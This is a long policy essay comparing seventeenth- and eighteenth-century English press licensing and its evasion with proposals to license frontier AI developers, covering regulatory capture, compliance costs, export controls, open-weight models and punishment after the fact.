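When the Stationers' Company policed its own market, its officers put more energy into enforcing property rights than into suppressing sedition. Kazan notes that Roger L'Estrange pointed out in 1663 that, despite all the seditious books since the Restoration, no bookseller had paid a fine and only one had been prosecuted. The traders alleged that the officers and other patent holders bought three horses and sent the Company's clerk and beadle around England with a government messenger to seize supposed counterfeits. The search party took some books that the patent holders had printed themselves. The traders also accused patent holders of selling seized Dutch Bibles and then seizing them again from the buyers.

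They also accused the Company's officers of letting people erase entries in the register, or cut out leaves, and give the titles to others. Some authors lost their rights after handing over a manuscript to be licensed. These witnesses were hostile to the Company, but the opportunity for abuse was real, because a competitor of the Company's leaders had to prove his ownership from a book those leaders kept.

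None of the leading AI proposals lets developers police their rivals, so industry bodies are the closest thing to a guild. Ball describes the Frontier Model Forum as an early private governance body because it already helps developers share safety information that they might hesitate to exchange directly because of competition law. The Forum can't stop a company from releasing a model, but it would look much more like the Stationers' Company if a law made its standards binding on outsiders or required developers to join.

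Under Ball's own scheme, a government commission would license private bodies that had technical expertise and could show independence from industry. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its safety and security standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer in tort unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

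Joining is voluntary, so a newcomer could still release a model without a certificate. This makes the scheme a weaker barrier than a licence, but the newcomer would face lawsuits that its certified competitors were protected from, and large customers might refuse to buy from it. Ball himself expects business customers to value the certificate.

The more likely problem in Ball's scheme is leniency towards the firms that join, since they choose their own overseer. The commission could revoke a negligent overseer's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection from lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax overseers. But if one overseer certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure. Officials might then tolerate a lot of poor oversight before acting.

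Staffing is another difficulty, because many of the people who can examine a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one and may still own its shares. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of them on the staff. The idea itself also has a link to the industry. Ball draws heavily on a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and discloses that Anthropic is among the firms the scheme would cover. A legislature should therefore hear from developers who had no part in designing the scheme, though the link is no reason to reject it. Tom's Hardware reports that Ball went further in May 2026, when he and Ben Buchanan, an outside adviser to Anthropic, urged Congress to make audits of developers' safety claims compulsory.

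Companies can also supply evidence about one another. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published useful results from safety tests that each had run, by agreement, on the other's models. Complaints to the government are more adversarial. In March 2025 OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek to the White House as "state-controlled" and urged restrictions on Chinese models. A competitor may well be the first to notice a dangerous flaw, so a regulator should accept reports from competitors. It should also repeat the test itself before delaying a release, tell the accused developer what the report alleges, and apply the same test to the company that complained.

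### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

A rule can keep competitors out, even if nobody wrote or enforced it for that purpose, when complying costs every firm the same amount. In the invented example below, a licence costs each developer $5 million in tests, paperwork and staff, whatever the size of its model. The last column shows the burden if the law exempts developers with training budgets below $100 million.

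| Training budget | Cost as a share of budget, no exemption | Cost as a share of budget, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Relative to budget, the same bill would be a hundred times heavier for the smallest developer than for the largest. The exemption spares the small developer that bill and gives it a slight advantage. But a company planning to spend $101 million could save $5 million by spending $99 million instead, so some would stay just below the threshold. The government could reduce this incentive by charging a fee that rises with spending. A fee of 1 per cent on spending above $100 million would be zero at the threshold and $9 million at $1 billion. However, the government can adjust only its own charges, and much of the $5 million would go on the developer's own staff and experiments.

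Delay is harder to show in the table. A start-up with enough cash for a year loses a quarter of that time if an examiner takes three months to decide. A large company can cover its expenses with sales of its earlier models while it waits.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. This would keep the exemption stable as the frontier moves. Ball estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper in roughly a year, so a model that costs $100 million to train this year would cost about $10 million next year. If the model's capability triggered the licence requirement, a small developer that trained an equally capable model next year would need a licence and face the 50 per cent burden. If the company's budget were the trigger instead, that developer would be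 exempt, even if its model had dangerous capabilities.

The exemption therefore helps competition most in the cases where it leaves the public least protected. The government could instead pay for the tests when a small developer's model comes near a dangerous threshold. If this cut the developer's cost from $5 million to $500,000, it would fall from 50 per cent of a $10 million budget to 5 per cent, and the model would still be tested.

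The press laws had fixed costs too. Every master printer had to find sureties for a £300 bond, whatever the size of his shop. The anonymous pamphleteer of 1693 blamed licensing for costs of £20 to £40 a year, about what a London labourer earned. Kazan says licensers were unpaid, which would have given them a reason to charge applicants. A bookseller's total bill for per-manuscript fees would have risen with his output, so the fees were probably less of an obstacle to a newcomer than the bond or the limit of twenty master printers.

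### What drug approval has done to entry

The best evidence on how an approval system affects small firms comes from medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the usual fixed-cost argument that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't hire lawyers and survive a delay as big companies can. It adds that mainly large companies endure the drug approval process. This observation proves little on its own, because large companies might dominate an industry with expensive research whatever the rules.

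The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the effects in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), a study of American drug companies after Congress tightened approval in 1962. He found that smaller companies' research became far less productive. Larger companies' research suffered less, and weaker competition raised their sales enough to make up for it. This is better evidence for the fixed-cost argument than a count of who holds approvals today. But small companies later found a way in, and many biotechnology firms now discover a drug and then sell it to, or share the rights with, a larger company that can pay for the final trials. This produces new drugs but does little to weaken the established sellers.

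The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has shown that a regulator can favour established firms without being under their influence. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), he modelled an agency that learns about a drug while patients press for its release. The pressure is strongest when a disease has no treatment, so the first drug tends to be approved faster than later ones, even if a later one is better. The first company's head start looks like a favour, although the agency was only responding to patients' need.

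An AI regulator might instead favour later entrants. If it approved any model that added little to the danger from models already available, the first developer to reach a new capability would face the hardest examination, and its imitators would benefit from tests it had paid for.

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, caution that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. Drug regulators agree on how to run a trial. Neel Guha and his co-authors, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, stress that AI still lacks technical consensus on the standards a licence would apply. This lack of consensus gives more influence to the companies with the most testing experience.

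A government can also lower its fees for small firms, as the FDA does. The agency charges more than $4 million to review an application supported by clinical data, but can waive the fee for a small company's first product. The waiver doesn't cover the trials, which cost much more.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives an argument for approval that also starts from the power of large companies. Drug makers comply because they can't sell without permission, while rich technology firms can treat a fine as a routine expense. A $5 million fine would cripple the developer in the table with $10 million but barely affect the one with $1 billion. A large company would find it harder to buy its way out of a control on release. This is a good reason to license the largest developers, but it doesn't justify extending the requirement to small ones.

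### What the companies have asked for

Sam Altman's other statements and OpenAI's lobbying fit poorly with the usual reading of his 2023 request for a licensing agency as evidence that AI companies want a barrier against competitors. At the Senate hearing where he made the request, he also said that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter regulation in Europe, pressing officials not to class general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

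In 2026 Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block deployment. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Amodei's company, Anthropic, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of harming start-ups. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks pointed to Amodei's support for Kamala Harris and Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials. Those facts are evidence of political sympathies, but they don't show that Anthropic wanted rules to exclude its competitors.

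Anthropic was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying by late 2025, according to a Washington Examiner figure that Tom's Hardware repeats, and it gave $20 million to a political group that wants stricter oversight of AI. But California's SB 53, one of the laws it supported, puts most of its duties on large developers such as Anthropic, so supporting it would be a poor way to burden start-ups. Anthropic could still benefit indirectly if customers came to prefer a supplier with a reputation for safety.

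Other established companies have paid to prevent strict rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political group with more than $100 million to spend opposing such rules. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its opposition fits the theory that regulation hurts newcomers. Brockman's opposition is harder to explain if a licence would mainly protect companies like OpenAI. Perhaps he expected the delay and loss of control to hurt OpenAI more than the protection would help it.

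The companies' motives may matter less than both sides think. Rose argues that the leaders of the Stationers' Company saw themselves as defenders of order and decency, though Milton and Locke thought them greedy. When they asked Parliament to restore licensing in 1643, their spokesman Henry Parker praised "well ordered Printing". They may have been sincere, but readers still paid threepence for a penny almanac. An AI executive can likewise sincerely fear catastrophe and support a rule that also benefits his company, so a rule's effect on other developers is better evidence than what its supporters say about it.

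### Concentration without a licence

Supporters of licensing can reply that only a handful of companies could build frontier models even before any government required permission. The main obstacles were obtaining computing power, data and skilled staff. A $5 million licence would make little difference to a company that first had to raise $1 billion.

This reply is strong if the licence covers only frontier models, because printing was easier to enter. Presses were cheap, many trained men wanted to run one, and the number in London tripled within ten years of the Act's end. Nobody would expect abolishing an AI licence to triple the number of frontier laboratories. The reply fails if the licence also covers cheaper models, which many more developers could build. It also leaves out the companies that release open-weight models, which put the most pressure on the leaders' prices. A user who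 can download a good open-weight model has less reason to pay for a slightly better one, so a licence that discouraged only a few of these companies could still make the market less competitive.

In 2026, the government put pressure on Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel its $200 million contract and to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced it to hand over its technology. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models. A captured regulator would be unlikely to treat one of the industry's richest companies this way.

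The Stationers' Company had also learned that the Crown could revoke its privileges. In 1684 Charles II made the London companies surrender their charters, and the Stationers received a new one that let the king remove the Company's officers. Four years later, according to *Reasons humbly offered to be considered before the Act for Printing*, the Company's leaders were asking James II for help against Oxford's printers and letting their warehouse keeper sell Catholic books in return. The charge comes from their enemies, but a guild that could lose its privileges whenever the king chose had good reason to please him.

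Capture and political control can therefore grow together. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in July 2026 that the White House's vetting of models invited both, because nobody knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Without a known standard to meet, a company has to cultivate officials, and the largest companies can do that best. If the government published its limits and had to approve any model that met them, small developers could get approval without connections, and large ones would have less to fear from losing theirs.

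## Who can evade the licence

A published limit works only on developers who submit their models for testing. The 1662 Act had the same weakness, since a printer who skipped the licenser faced punishment only if caught. The surviving records give some idea of how often printers did this, but a less precise one than the published percentages suggest.

### Counting the licensed books

The simplest way to measure compliance is to count how many surviving titles appear in the Stationers' Company's register. By that measure, compliance was poor. Only 20 per cent of the titles from 1644 were registered, and Nipps (2014) writes in *Cum privilegio* that far more unregistered titles than registered ones reached the market after the 1662 Act.

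But an unregistered book could still have a licence. Robertson explains that a bookseller could get both permissions and then skip the register entry to save a fee of fourpence. Late in the century, booksellers often owned shares in a title, and many stopped using the register because it was poorly suited to shared ownership. Books from the university presses and books under royal patent did not need an entry. In 1676 at least 148 unregistered books carried genuine licences. A missing imprimatur doesn't show that a book was unlicensed either, because only a fraction of licensed works displayed one. Robertson quotes N. H. Keeble's conclusion that the amount of unlicensed printing "is impossible to compute".

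Lost books also make evasion hard to measure. *An analysis of the Stationers' Company Register, lost books and printing*, a doctoral thesis on the years 1557 to 1640, uses the register to identify books of which no copy survives. This method can't find lost books that were never registered, and a ballad from a secret press may have left no trace. Nobody can be sure whether unregistered books are overrepresented or underrepresented among the surviving titles.

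The number of printing houses is better evidence, because a workshop is harder to overlook than a missing signature. Nipps thinks London may have had three times the permitted twenty houses soon after 1662. That doesn't prove lawbreaking, since the Act let existing masters carry on until they died. But Michael Treadwell, whom Robertson cites, counts about forty-five houses in 1695, more than thirty years after the Act. Some may have opened while it was out of force between 1679 and 1685. Even so, the government never got the small, easily watched trade it wanted.

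Enforcement still had some effect. In July 1664 Roger L'Estrange said that he and his deputies had recently seized more than 31,000 pamphlets, and in 1670 he claimed to have suppressed over 600 different ones. He was describing his own success and may well have exaggerated, but Robertson points out that even half that number would be a lot. Officials could also reduce the printing of a popular book. After the 38 English editions of *Eikon Basilike* in 1649, only four more appeared in Britain between 1650 and 1660, all from one devoted royalist, though some of that fall must have been due to buyers already owning a copy.

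### Hidden presses and foreign printers

Printers could take a hand press apart and move it by cart. In 1588 a group of Puritans began printing attacks on the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate, moving their press between sympathetic households in the south and the Midlands. The first tract's title page jokingly gave its place of printing as "oversea, in Europe". Officials took about ten months to catch the printers, near Manchester.

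Other false imprints were meant to deceive. In 1584 the London printer John Wolfe published Machiavelli in Italian with a title page that falsely gave Palermo as the place of printing. In the 1630s Amsterdam printers were still putting "London" and "1599" on new copies of the Geneva Bible, a translation that Puritans liked and Archbishop Laud disliked. Laud said at his trial that Bibles from Amsterdam were better printed than English ones and cheaper even after shipping.

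English officials could not search houses in the Dutch Republic, although they could sometimes persuade Dutch officials to do it for them. In 1619 the English ambassador got the authorities in Leiden to close a press run by William Brewster. Other printers there continued to supply English readers.

Secret presses also worked in London. In October 1641 the Company's officers complained to the House of Lords about one in an "obscure place" in Holborn, whose operators disputed the officers' right to search it. Mendle (1995), in *De facto freedom, de facto authority*, notes that the officers now based this right on an order the Lords had made in March and on long custom. They did not mention the royal charter or Star Chamber, which had become embarrassing.

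### The printer John Twyn

The most severe case under Charles II began in October 1663, when L'Estrange and his men raided John Twyn's printing house near Smithfield. They arrived before dawn and heard people at work. Twyn kept them waiting at the door while his workmen tried to break up the type, but they still found sheets of a book arguing that the people could call a king to account and take up arms against him.

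Twyn said he had not read it and refused to name the author. In February 1664 a jury at the Old Bailey convicted him of high treason, and the executioner hanged, drew and quartered him.

The charge was treason, which the prosecution could bring without the Licensing Act. The Act helped L'Estrange find the book, but its penalties did not include death. The execution probably frightened other printers, as Robertson argues, though nobody can count the books they turned down as a result. Secret printing continued, and L'Estrange was still boasting of seizures six years later.

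### The people who did the searching

Stationers knew the trade well enough to make good informers, but they could also warn each other when a search was coming. In April 1643 Henry Parker told Parliament on behalf of the Stationers' Company that its members were not pursuing offenders as keenly as Parliament wished, partly because they lacked "true encouragement", which Robertson takes to mean money.

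A forbidden book could be worth more than a permitted one. When the Commons ordered the burning of Sir Edward Dering's speeches in 1642, a gentleman in Kent complained that he could have bought the book for 14 pence the night before. A searcher who found a stack of such books could hand them in or sell them. Mendle notes that two parties to a dispute over imported Bibles before the court of High Commission had bought the books from a corrupt customs agent. The bookseller John Dunton later wrote that L'Estrange himself would "wink at" unlicensed books if the printer's wife smiled at him. This is gossip, but it suggests what people in the trade were ready to believe.

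The Company sometimes recruited the people it had been chasing. Wolfe had led a revolt of poorer printers against the royal patents before he printed his Machiavelli. By 1587 the Company had made him its beadle, an officer who took part in searches. The next year he helped seize the press of the Puritan printer Robert Waldegrave, who then went to work for Martin Marprelate.

Reutcke (2020), in *'Very Knaves Besides'*, studies how three enforcers of the 1662 Act treated illegal Catholic books in London: the Company, L'Estrange, and Henry Compton, the bishop of London. All three used the Act for their own purposes, and at times they informally tolerated the people who made and sold Catholic books. She doubts that full enforcement was ever the aim and suggests that Parliament kept renewing the Act because it was so flexible.

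If she is right, officials chose to leave some illegal books alone, so a count of illegal books overstates how badly the Act failed. Nor does the count show how many books a determined government could have stopped.

### What the surge of 1641 shows

The abolition of Star Chamber and High Commission in July 1641 comes closest to a natural experiment. Dobranski reports 625 published items in 1639, 848 in 1640, 2,034 in 1641 and 3,666 in 1642. If the older view of censorship is right, the courts had been holding back about three-quarters of what people wanted to print.

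The timing doesn't quite fit, because output rose by 36 per cent in 1640, before either court was abolished, and Robertson describes the press as unmanageable by the end of that year. By March 1641 the Lords were already investigating unlicensed books, with the Company's help. Fear of punishment seems to have weakened before the law changed. Output was highest in 1642, when Parliament was issuing new restrictions. In January it required printers to have the author's consent. In August, the month the civil war began, it banned false or scandalous pamphlets about its proceedings and gave the Company power to search for them.

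When licensing ended in 1695, in calmer times, average output rose by only 23 per cent. The crisis therefore probably explains most of the rise after 1640. The comparison isn't exact, because Robertson considers the licensing of the 1630s the strictest of the century, so its collapse would have allowed a larger increase in printing.

The speed of the increase is better evidence about evasion than its size. Printers could not have trained a new workforce in two years, so most of the presses and workmen behind the pamphlets of 1642 must have been there in 1640. Mendle describes junior members of the Company, outsiders, street hawkers and young writers, several of them Cambridge drop-outs, who kept up a lively tabloid trade. Licensing had restrained a large and capable trade mostly through fear.

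### Five things that made evasion easy

The English cases suggest five conditions that help people evade a licence. Frontier AI meets some of them, but which ones depends on whether someone is training a new model or running one that is already public.

| Condition | English printing | Training a frontier model | Running a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap equipment | A press fitted in a cellar | No, it takes a vast number of scarce chips | Fairly cheap, since users can rent computers by the hour |
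| Many skilled people | Hundreds of journeymen | Few teams have done it | Many programmers can do it |
| Foreign supply | Dutch printers | Yes, chiefly China | Yes, by download |
| Eager buyers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcers with divided interests | Stationers, customs men | Chip sellers, and governments that want to lead in AI | Hosting sites and cloud companies |

Training is much easier to police than printing was, mainly because of the equipment it requires. A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A large data centre also needs as much electricity as a city. L'Estrange had to listen at doors for unlicensed presses, but a regulator looking for unlicensed training runs can start by checking chip sales and power contracts.

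Companies can evade even controls on chips. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls have so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but Chinese companies are finding workarounds. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes one: Chinese firms may have obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. The Commerce Department issued guidance to stop this, but data centres that already had the chips could keep operating, and experts still worried about front companies. In January 2025, a US official had warned that China would stockpile hardware and use data centres in third countries if the government froze its new export rules, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI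 export controls aimed at China* (2025).

Smuggling some chips does limited damage, though, because a developer that smuggles in a tenth of the chips it wanted can train only a smaller model, or train more slowly.

The enforcers' interests are divided here too, because a government's own companies lose a sale every time it blocks a chip. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, opposed the rules of January 2025. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. A share in the sales gives a government a reason to allow them, whereas under the 1662 Act the king took half the penalty on pirated books, which gave him a reason to want the law enforced.

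The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of such controls, argues that governments overrate the long-term importance of computing power. It would focus more on the places where people use AI, such as cloud services and identity checks. This is good advice for models that already exist, but for a model that nobody has trained yet, chips are still the best thing to watch.

### When the weights are public

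Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For a licence, those would be the chips and the developer. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

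How easily a ban on publishing model weights could be evaded depends on whom it covers. A government could forbid its own companies to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. This would be fairly easy to enforce, because only a few known companies can produce such models and they have a lot to lose. It could also forbid websites and cloud companies to distribute or run banned models. The main sites would probably comply, as several of the largest are American, but copies would remain on foreign sites and private computers.

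The last option is to punish people for having the weights. Officials would need to search private computers for a file that fits on a few hard drives and that its owner can rename. The 1662 Act let searchers enter printers' houses at any hour, but London still had forty-five printing houses. A ban on possession would require more intrusive searches of far more people, and would probably catch mostly hobbyists and researchers.

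A ban on domestic publishers would also leave foreign models available, and Dutch Bibles undermined Laud's controls in a similar way. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models. This argument is convincing against a broad ban but weaker against a narrow one, because a university that wants a model for translation doesn't need one that can write working exploits. Tech Policy Press takes a sensible middle position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that they should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

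### A licence in Beijing

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their availability depends heavily on what China's government allows. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected a clampdown since DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, but releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" but also asked for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

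Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares their use of free weights to attract customers for related paid services with the strategy of the telecoms company Huawei. English printers faced no similar competition, since Amsterdam's printers charged for their Bibles.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports that the ministry partly wanted to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. Exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, while the public had until 15 November to comment. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban all exports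 of some technology, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

The draft would do little to stop the leak that worries other governments. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. A company that publishes its next model openly might therefore face only a light check, depending on how officials read the final text.

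Still, the draft gives Beijing a way to withhold a model. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. In September China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. None of this sets a shared limit on what developers may release. But in 1619 the English ambassador needed only one town to act against one press. An agreement on frontier models would have to bind two governments and perhaps a dozen companies, a much smaller group than all the printers of the Dutch Republic.

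### Copying and theft

A developer can also evade a licence by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of one that regulators have already approved. The copy costs less than the original, and its developer need not apply to the regulator that approved the original. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. The company responded partly by stopping users from altering the record of a conversation, because such changes had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

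A rival can start copying a hosted model from its answers only once it has access to the model, and the model's developer can close suspicious accounts. But a licensing system that approves hosted models too easily would also make more material available for copying. An examiner deciding whether a hosted model is safe should therefore ask how much of its ability a rival could reproduce from its answers.

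Theft would be worse because the thief gets the whole model, which is partly why Salvador's scheme makes security a condition of training. The English licenser faced a smaller version of this problem. A manuscript could be stolen between his desk and the printer, but the thief still needed a press to print it.

The government lifted its June 2026 restriction on Anthropic within three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Those alternatives must have made the order look less useful. But Cody also reports that the government lifted it after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, so officials may simply have got what they wanted.

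### How quickly a threshold leaks

Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $300 million to reach today, and that only developers who can spend that much need watching. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

$300 million ÷ rᵗ

If the cost of the capability fell threefold each year, it would be about $11 million after three years. That rate is only an assumption. Salvador's figure is roughly fourfold a year from better algorithms alone, and Dean Ball's 2025 estimate for the whole cost of a given capability is about tenfold a year.

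| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (assumed) | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million | 3.1 years |
| Fourfold (Salvador) | $75 million | $19 million | $4.7 million | 2.5 years |
| Tenfold (Ball) | $30 million | $3 million | $0.3 million | 1.5 years |

At Ball's rate, a regulator who began by watching a handful of companies would have to watch thousands of possible developers within three years. The tenfold rate is unlikely to hold exactly, and besides money, a newcomer needs chips, data and people who know which methods work. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold would not work for long.

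Most people who want a capability won't have to train a model for it, because they can wait for someone else to publish one. If the licence doesn't cover open-weight developers, the table therefore overstates how long it would hold. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has shrunk to about four months. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, put the performance gap between the best open and closed models at about 15 per cent. That figure is harder to use, because 15 per cent could mean two months or two years depending on how fast scores are rising. The four-month figure is the better guide for hacking, but the gap for biology could be quite different.

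A licence that covered only closed American models might delay public access to a new hacking ability by about four months. If it also covered the leading open-weight developers, falling costs would limit the delay, which could exceed a year.

### What a few months are worth

People who call licensing useless if some can evade it have a good point about copying. When L'Estrange seized a thousand pamphlets, somebody had to pay to print a thousand more, so partial enforcement gave partial protection. The same doesn't hold for AI models, because a single published model can be copied to supply every attacker.

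Even if a developer evades the licence, its model may appear months later than the first such model would have without licensing. Whether that delay helps depends on what happens in the meantime. Political pamphlets often lose their force with time. An attack on a bill is little use after the vote, so a censor who delayed it by a month might have won completely. Instructions for making a virus will be as dangerous in a year as they are now. Hacking ability falls in between, because attackers can no longer use the flaws that people have repaired.

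As an invented example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders who get it early can repair 150 a month. After a four-month delay, 600 flaws would have a fix. If only half of all organisations install the fixes, the average organisation would still be open to 700 flaws. If the regulator had kept the model from defenders as well, the average organisation would be open to all 1,000, and the delay would have achieved nothing.

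A four-month delay is probably too short to develop a vaccine against a biological weapon. Covid vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but Britain did not approve the first fully tested one until December 2020, about eleven months after scientists had the virus's genetic sequence. The delay would help more if governments used it for something quicker, such as making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

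Delay also harms everyone who would have used the model well. In a separate commentary, the International Center for Law & Economics supports a healthy mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and would abandon export controls that fail. A hospital with little money may depend on a free model to check its own systems. This is a strong reason to end a restriction once defenders have had their head start, but it doesn't show that attackers should get the model on the same day as defenders.

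A regulator that refuses to license a model should estimate how soon an equivalent will be available anyway, and say what it expects defenders to do before then. If the estimate is four months, the refusal should expire after about that long unless officials can show that an equivalent will take longer to arrive.

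## Punishment afterwards instead of permission beforehand

A regulator who refuses to license a model has to estimate the harm in advance. A government that punishes people afterwards can wait to see what harm occurs, and John Locke wanted the law on books to work that way. In a passage of his 1694 memorandum that Deazley quotes, he proposed banning the sale of any book that did not name its printer or bookseller. If the book broke the law, the person named would answer for it as though he had written it, unless he could produce whoever had given it to him. Officials could then trace the book back to its author or to someone who could name nobody else.

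Locke thought this was the only restraint that printing needed. It depends on three conditions, although he spelled out only the first:

1. The authorities can identify someone to answer for the act.
2. A court can judge afterwards whether the act was unlawful and what harm it did.
3. The likely penalty is heavy enough to deter.

Defenders of licensing replied that punishment came too late. Robertson quotes a writer of 1699 who compared bad books to a disease and argued that licensing stopped it at its source, while penal laws acted only after the "Infection" had spread.

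John Oldmixon, a Whig pamphleteer who opposed licensing, argued in 1714 that pamphlets "work slowly", that one often spoils the effect of another, and that officials can find the people who publish them. But he was much more worried about halfpenny papers and ballads, which street sellers used to stir up crowds, and he thought this faster-acting print needed firmer treatment.

### What replaced the licenser

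In May 1695, within weeks of the Licensing Act's end, the Lords Justices, who governed while William III was abroad, declared that the common law could still punish seditious libel. In such a trial, the jury decided whether the defendant had published the words and whether they meant what the prosecutor said they meant. The judge decided whether they were seditious, a question Parliament did not give to juries until 1792. Truth was no defence. A court could judge a book after it was published, but by a standard almost as loose as the licensers' had been.

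The 1662 Act had required printers to put their names on their work, but that duty ended with the Act, and Parliament did not restore a general requirement until 1799. Daniel Defoe's case shows how the system worked without compulsory names. In December 1702 he anonymously published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a satire that pretended to recommend crushing Protestants outside the Church of England. The government offered £50 for his capture but did not find him until May. A court fined him and made him stand in the pillory three times. Defoe himself proposed compulsory imprints in 1704 and again in 1709. In 1711 William Mascall went further and proposed that publishers register every title, swear to the number of copies, and face punishment for libel if they hid a name behind initials or dashes.

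Officials could also use general warrants, which let them search or make arrests without naming a suspect. The secretaries of state had issued very broad warrants under the 1662 Act. In May 1695 the government's two senior lawyers advised that officials now needed sworn information about a particular place before searching for presses. Deazley cites the historian Laurence Hanson's view that the secretaries had lost none of their powers. Robertson shows that the warrants became narrower in practice, since most of the later ones that government lawyers collected in the 1760s gave at least the title of the offending work. But in 1763 officials used a general warrant to arrest nearly fifty people over one issue of John Wilkes's newspaper, *The North Briton*. The courts then ruled against such warrants.

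From August 1712, a stamp duty made cheap print more expensive. The duty on a half-sheet newspaper was a halfpenny a copy, a heavy tax on something that often sold for a penny. Publishers soon found that a paper of a sheet and a half counted as a pamphlet, which was taxed at two shillings a sheet for the whole edition. On 1,000 copies, this cut the duty from more than £2 to three shillings. Parliament closed the loophole in 1725. To enforce the duty, the law let anyone reprint a pamphlet whose publisher had not paid it (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710*).

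Printing Parliament's debates was a breach of privilege, and either house could lock up the printer until the session ended. Ministers also paid for favourable writing. Alan Downie thinks this success in managing opinion was the main reason governments could do without licensing.

The harshest penalty was death. Around 1720 the state hanged John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old apprentice, for printing a pamphlet that supported the exiled Stuarts. He was the last person in England to die for printing sedition or treason. The historian John Feather calls it "nonsense" to suppose that England suddenly gained a free press in the modern sense, and these controls support his view. Still, a writer could now publish first and defend the work afterwards, which the 1662 Act had prohibited.

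### The bills that failed

Deazley counts twelve attempts to regulate the press by statute in the ten years after the Commons rejected renewal. Only one passed, and it dealt with blasphemy. Not all the failed bills proposed licensing. Archbishop Thomas Tenison's did not, and he complained that MPs rejected them simply because they were "bills of restraint".

The Commons threw out a bill in 1699 because, according to the MP William Cowper, members thought that letting any one person judge what was fit to publish was contrary to the liberty of a free people. The Commons had not included this argument in their reasons for dropping the Act in 1695. Whatever MPs believed then, some were defending unlicensed printing on principle four years later.

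In about 1712, an anonymous lawyer tried to save press licensing by fixing its best-known faults. He wanted more licensers, no fees, a time limit for reading each manuscript, and a role for Protestant dissenters in licensing their own religious books. He also wanted stiffer penalties. Modern reformers recommend similar protections for AI developers, but his failure suggests that better procedures may not save a licensing system if legislators object to the power itself.

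### A property right without a censor

Booksellers still wanted protection from pirates, and in December 1709 a group of them petitioned the Commons for it. The result was the Statute of Anne, the world's first copyright statute, which took effect in April 1710. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever had bought the rights, the sole right to print it for fourteen years. If the author was still alive at the end, the right returned to him for another fourteen. Books already in print got twenty-one years.

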